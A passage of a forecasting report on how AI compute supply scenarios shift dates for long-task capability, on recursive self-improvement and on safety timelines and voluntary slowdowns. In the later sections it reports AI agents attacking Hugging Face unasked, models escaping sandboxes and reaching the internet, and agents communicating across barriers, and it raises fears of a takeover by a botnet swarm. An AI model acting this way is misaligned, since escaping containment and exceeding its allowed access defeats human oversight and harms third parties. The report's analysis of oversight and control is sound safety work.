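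A developer can also postpone the effect by moving computing from experiments to training. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another one to two years. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs. If total research computing doubles in a year, but the developer raises training compute fivefold by cutting the share for experiments from 90% to 75%, the equations give growth in time horizon of about 2.6x instead of 1.8x (own arithmetic). A developer can do this only a few times before too little computing is left for experiments.

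### A worked example

Going from 16 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and, with a doubling time of 218 days, projected one-month tasks in late 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. Starting from Astra's 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and doubling every four months gives a date of about May 2027 for the same tasks (own arithmetic).

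It is unclear why the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the drop, much as Ord does, to the early expansion of reinforcement learning, which took little compute. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

### Dates for the five scenarios

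The dates below assume that the time horizon reaches 80 hours at the end of 2026, one doubling after Astra. They also assume that the recent four-month doubling time goes with growth in AI computing of about 2.5x a year. The rule then gives:

doubling time = 4 months × ln 2.5 ÷ ln(yearly growth of computing)

In the supply-limited growth scenario, installed AI computing grows 1.78x a year to 2030, so each doubling in AI capability takes 6.3 months (4 × 0.92 ÷ 0.58). After 2030, each doubling takes about nine months. During the three flat years of the investment contraction scenario, a doubling takes more than three years.

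A work year is 2,000 hours. For 80% reliability, the table assumes that the 50% time horizon must be five times as long. The last column uses the older trend, in which OpenAI's research computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. All the dates are this report's own.

| Scenario | One month, 50% | One year, 50% | One year, 80% | One year, 50%, on the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
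| Supply keeps pace | mid-2027 | start of 2029 | start of 2030 | 2031 |
| Supply-limited growth | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | autumn 2030 | 2033 |
| Investment contraction | mid-2027 | early 2032 | mid-2033 | 2035 |
| Blocked and relocated | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | autumn 2030 | 2033 |
| Efficiency replaces construction | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | early 2031 | end of 2033 |

One-month tasks are so close that their dates hardly differ between scenarios. For one-year tasks at 80% reliability, the dates in four of the scenarios are within about 13 months of each other, and only the contraction causes a long delay. The choice of trend matters more than most of the differences between scenarios. In supply-limited growth, the older trend puts one-year tasks almost four years later.

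The table also assumes that a leading developer's research computing speeds up and slows down with the world total. OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the 2.5x used here. Calibrating on the fourfold rate makes every doubling take about 50% longer, which moves the date for one-year tasks at 50% reliability under supply-limited growth to autumn 2030. The dates for the efficiency scenario are probably too late, because that scenario assumes methods improve faster than experimental compute alone would allow.

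### Can research labour replace computing?

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, each improvement in AI adds research labour, which can improve AI further. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that scarce computing need not stop this loop, because better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models. Sceptics reply that many methods work on small models and fail on large ones, so they still need testing near full scale.

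Economists describe this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs like this, where w is the weight on computing:

research effort = [w × computing^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour can replace computing if σ is above 1, but extra labour soon stops helping if σ is below 1. With equal weights and fixed computing, ten times as much labour raises research effort 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0. When σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort (own arithmetic).

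Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. When computing is measured in calculations, σ is 2.58, which means companies readily replaced labour with computing. But frontier models also grew, so a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When computing is measured in full-scale experiments, σ falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

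The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. The later finding that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 suggests a very different ratio. A different but constant ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of computing, and a different method lowers it to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

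A σ above 1 can produce runaway progress only if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Training compute could be a second bottleneck. Some evidence suggests that improvements in methods have helped large models more than small ones, with yearly gains of 2.5x at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale. If so, AI researchers might discover better methods that bring little benefit until someone builds a larger cluster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of the loop from October 2026, leaves both computing bottlenecks for later research, so it can't settle the question either.

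### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask how much a better model raises research effort, whatever the mechanism. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if:

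return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better methods > 1

They set the first term at about 1 because methods and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The third term is about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points (own arithmetic). The condition therefore holds if one extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

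Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, so the true figure is probably lower, but they also think it has been rising.

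A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. With a 9% gain per point, its strength is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to further improvements worth 60% of it, then 36%, and so on. The total is about 2.4 times the original gain (own arithmetic). But growth still depends on added chips and staff, so a compute slowdown slows progress. Above the threshold, progress can speed up even if installed computing stays flat.

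In a METR research note (2026), two of the authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". The strongest reason to expect the loop to fade comes from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Early gains come quickly, but people still have to pick the higher ones.

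METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and by the later stages a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *metr introduces a new metric*. The contest may understate what agents can do, because human contributors had already found most of the easy gains.

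### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Its median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with those of the company's own researchers. An April 2026 model did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

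METR's report of 5 November, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, is the best evidence of how much faster the models are improving, which use and spending don't measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

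This is direct evidence against a strict version of the Whitfill rule, under which progress can't double in speed unless research computing also grows faster. It doesn't refute the rule outright, because experimental compute could have accelerated while training compute did not, and Anthropic's total spending on computing rose almost fourfold in a year. But METR attributes the change to AI, so faster growth in experimental compute is unlikely to explain most of it.

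The report has several weaknesses. Outsiders can't check its conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but has low confidence in this.

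Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* came closer in 2025, predicting substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

Anthropic's staff said in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five index points higher than Mythos 5 (own arithmetic). METR calls these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The loop may be close to the threshold, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether it is above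 or below it.

### How the dates move under each view

The next table shows when AI would complete one-year tasks at 80% reliability under four views of AI research. All the dates are this report's own.

| View | Supply keeps pace | Supply-limited growth | Investment contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing limits both training and research | start of 2030 | autumn 2030 | mid-2033 |
| AI labour replaces lost experiments, but training compute still matters | summer 2029 | late 2029 | mid-2030 |
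| AI makes up for any compute slowdown | spring 2029 | spring 2029 | spring 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 |

In the second view, methods keep improving at their present rate, and only the half of horizon growth that comes from training compute slows down. A contraction then causes a delay of about seven months relative to supply-limited growth, instead of almost three years. In the third view, the time horizon keeps doubling every four months. In the fourth, progress accelerates until the time horizon becomes infinite in spring 2030. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a system with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of any length, but would not necessarily be able to do everything.

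The second view fits the current evidence best. AI has sped up research at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the first view. The last two views require AI to replace training compute as well, and no published measurement shows AI doing that. A contraction would also cut the computing available to run AI systems as researchers, so even the second view may understate the delay.

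### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes the most detailed forecasts that include a software feedback loop. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Not counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

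Their dates then moved earlier. In the April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He did so partly because he now thought a one-year time horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, instead of three years. His new date is close to the date in the fourth row of the table above, and almost a year earlier than steady four-month doublings imply.

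By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding. They also noted strong disagreement about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, but these barely changed their dates.

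METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

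This forecast relies heavily on one company's estimate, and METR puts the total speed-up between 1.3x and 3x. At the low end, progress would be behind the group's own scenario. A superhuman researcher also has to choose promising directions and judge unclear results, and METR found in its November tests that AI was weakest at this kind of work. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A date in 2027 is possible, but the evidence is much stronger for automated coding than for automated research.

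## Judging which scenario changes the time left for safety work

Delaying a dangerous capability helps only if safety methods improve in the meantime. A safety timeline therefore compares two waits:

safety timeline = time until AI reaches capabilities that present safety methods can't handle − time needed to make those methods adequate

A positive result means the methods are ready before the capability arrives, and a negative result means the reverse. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four kinds of work that extra time could allow: better monitoring and isolation of models, alignment (keeping models safe as they grow more capable), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them), and testing.

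A scenario can change when the critical capability arrives or when adequate safety methods are ready. Suppose the capability is completing one-year tasks at 80% reliability, and the methods need four more years of work at today's pace, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. If compute limits both training and research, the capability arrives in autumn 2030 under supply-limited growth, about four months before the methods are ready. Under an investment contraction, it arrives in mid-2033, two and a half years after the methods are ready.

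But a contraction could also halve the pace of safety research from the start of 2028. The remaining three years of work would then take six, and the methods would be about six months late. Safety research would be slightly worse off than without the contraction, despite a delay of almost three years. In this example, a contraction helps only if safety research keeps more than about half its present pace (own arithmetic).

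### When a limit has to bind

A limit can delay only the progress that comes after it binds:

delay = (original date of the capability − date the limit binds) × (1 ÷ remaining speed − 1)

Suppose a limit binds at the start of 2030 and halves the speed of AI progress. It has no effect on a capability that arrives in 2028. A capability due at the start of 2031 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2034 arrives four years late.

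The next table applies the same reasoning to the scenarios, assuming that compute limits both training and research. Each column heading gives the date when a capability would arrive under supply-limited growth, and the entries show how far each other scenario moves that date (own arithmetic).

| Scenario | Due mid-2028 | Due autumn 2030 | Due mid-2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | 3 months earlier | 8 months earlier | 2 years earlier |
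| Investment contraction | 2 months later | 33 months later | 22 months later |
| Blocked and relocated | almost no change | 2 months later | 7 months later |
| Efficiency replaces construction | almost no change | 6 months later | 9 months later |

No shortage in these scenarios would help against a danger that arrives in 2027. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, only a decision to slow AI development could give safety work more time.

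### Ranking the scenarios

The ranking below compares each scenario with supply-limited growth because that is the most likely one. If computing limits both training and research, AI in this baseline can already be expected to complete one-year tasks at 80% reliability about 16 months later than it would if the length of tasks it can complete doubled steadily every four months.

A scenario also has to take effect before AI has largely automated AI research, because computing may matter less afterwards. We assumed a 95% chance that people still do much of the research at the start of 2027, 80% at the start of 2028, 60% at the start of 2029 and 35% at the start of 2031. We multiplied each scenario's probability by the figure for the year it starts to matter to get its chance of taking effect in time. For blocked construction, we used the 15% probability for 2031–2036, since most of its effect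 comes then. All of these probabilities are judgements.

| Rank | Scenario | Change in the date for one-year tasks at 80% reliability | Chance of acting in time | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investment contraction | 7–33 months later | 12% | less money for safety staff, but cheap computing for outside researchers |
| 2 | Supply keeps pace | 3–8 months earlier | 19% | large sites are easy to find, but evaluators have less time per model |
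| 3 | Efficiency replaces construction | 1–6 months later, or possibly earlier | 4% | compute thresholds and satellite images become less useful |
| 4 | Blocked and relocated | 0–2 months later | 5% | some large sites move to other jurisdictions |
| 5 | Supply-limited growth | none (yardstick) | not applicable | developers ration chips, and large sites remain easy to find |

The larger changes in the date apply if compute limits both training and research. The smaller ones apply if AI labour replaces lost experiments but training compute still matters, and this case fits the current evidence better. Even in this case, the contraction moves the date more than any other scenario. The efficiency scenario could bring the date forward if the methods that make AI cheaper also improve the most capable models. It ranks above blocked construction mainly because it damages oversight more.

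### Scarce computing and safety research

A developer short of chips may cut safety research first, because it rarely brings in money directly. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and safety researchers need experiments too.

OpenAI had to ration its computing in September 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, to preserve capacity for existing subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, the company stopped accepting new ones. Potential customers therefore bore at least part of the shortage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that a month earlier the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. But it paused after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, so the pause doesn't show what a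 company would do in an ordinary shortage.

The danger also depends on what is scarce. When chips are scarce, universities and independent evaluators pay high rents for them. In a contraction, rents fall and the same research budget buys more computing, although developers may dismiss safety staff. Much safety work studies existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so it can continue without larger training runs. The squeeze is therefore a serious risk inside large developers, but outside researchers could gain from a contraction if they keep their funding.

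### Catching up after a stall

A stall might only postpone progress, which would then come in a burst. In the contraction, owners put off replacing most of their chips until money returns. Replacing them all over two years with chips that do three times as much work on the same power would multiply installed computing by 1.7 each year without any new sites (own arithmetic).

The contraction path includes this effect, since computing grows 1.75x a year from 2032, compared with 1.5x under supply-limited growth. The earlier table therefore shows a shorter delay for a capability due in mid-2034 than for one due in autumn 2030. Some delay remains because, at the end of 2036, the contraction path still has only a little over half as much computing as supply-limited growth.

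Better methods are harder to accumulate for later use, because researchers need computing to find them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has been about 3.5x a year. In the contraction years computing grows only 1.1x a year, and under their rule methods would also improve by only about 1.1x a year. If AI researchers found ways around that limit, developers could use most of the gains immediately on the chips they had, though they would have to wait to use methods that need a larger cluster.

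A deliberate pause could lead to a larger jump in capability than a shortage would. Suppose all developers stopped large training runs for a year, but construction and small-scale research continued. Computing capacity would grow 1.78x and methods might improve 3.5x, so the next run could use about six times as much effective compute as the last one (own arithmetic). Safety researchers would gain a year, but then face a large jump in capability without intermediate models to study. Developers could reduce the jump by restarting in stages, or by also slowing experiments and chip purchases during the pause.

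### Sites that move abroad

If state governments block construction, some frontier sites will open abroad, where American permits, electricity tariffs and inspections don't apply. In the blocked scenario, only about 7 GW moves abroad by 2030, but the 2–4 GW that might go to the Gulf states could support a training run close to the largest that EPRI expects by then.

The most important safety rules apply to the developer, wherever its chips are. California's SB 53 works this way. An American company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would still have to answer to American regulators. Evaluators who work inside the company could also inspect its training records from its offices. The chips would need a license from the United States, which could require access for inspectors as a condition.

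This reply doesn't cover foreign developers. If a Gulf state company trained its own frontier model, the export licence might be the only American control over it, and the licence's conditions would be hard to enforce once the chips had arrived. Relocation therefore weakens oversight mainly when the developer moves with the site, or when the host government wants its own frontier model.

### Rules based on compute, and watching large sites

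Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of calculations. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 43 times less (own arithmetic). To keep covering models of that capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year, and the rule would eventually cover many harmless models too.

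Electricity use falls even faster in the efficiency scenario because chip performance per watt also rises 1.45x a year. The power needed to train a model of a given capability in a fixed time therefore falls about fivefold each year. A run that needs 1 GW today would need about 8 MW in three years (own arithmetic). An ordinary data centre could supply that, and satellite images would not reveal the run.

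Fixed compute thresholds still have some value, because the first developer to reach a dangerous capability will probably use a lot of compute. That gives regulators time to prepare before others can reach it with less. They have less time when methods improve quickly.

Another option is to base rules on capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes it as the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ, to be used alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has published its own progress on perplexity, although it considers this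 information commercially sensitive.

Better methods let developers build more capable models without crossing a compute threshold, but they don't help developers avoid a capability threshold. If perplexity is the measure of capability, developers would need a common procedure, because the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Regulators can't measure perplexity from outside the company, so they would have to trust the developer's figures or send in evaluators.

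### Delay by choice

A shortage slows all developers that need the scarce input, no matter how careful they are. A company can choose to delay as soon as a test goes wrong and continue once it has fixed the problem, but its competitors may not wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

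On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later reported 1,324, including Pachocki's and Amodei's. The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

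Amodei went further in September, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legal speed limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that under the law, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

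In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months (own arithmetic), which would provide the extra year Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

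| Developer | What it delayed | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | frontier training | weeks | over |
| OpenAI, September | training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining (the main first stage of training) of its next model | at least six weeks | due to start in January |
| Anthropic, November | use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | in force |

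OpenAI began the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some agents had reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another across barriers. Even a short pause can therefore produce specific improvements. OpenAI says this one put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

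During the pause, OpenAI also proposed tying future delays to evidence. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI hopes to build up to safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult.

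Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date of its next model and the new one. The company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real.

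### What physical limits offer a negotiated slowdown

Physical limits make it harder to quickly break an agreement on installed computing. New data centres and chip factories take years to build, so the other parties would have time to notice and respond. Inspectors could also count most new AI chips at the few plants that package them. A developer that pauses also falls less far behind if its competitors are waiting for chips and power.

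Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. A company that used a tenth of its research computing for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could stop its experiments and start a run ten times as large without buying a chip (own arithmetic). Satellite images can't show that change, or whether a developer is using its new model to build the next one, so an agreement would need evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they are holding some of it back to protect their intellectual property.

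Chip controls also affect who would join an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions make a slowdown among American companies less risky, but give China a reason to see the plan as containment. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" and that President Trump also rejected a slowdown. China might want looser chip controls in return for a commitment to slow down, but loosening them would shrink the lead that makes a slowdown acceptable in the United States.
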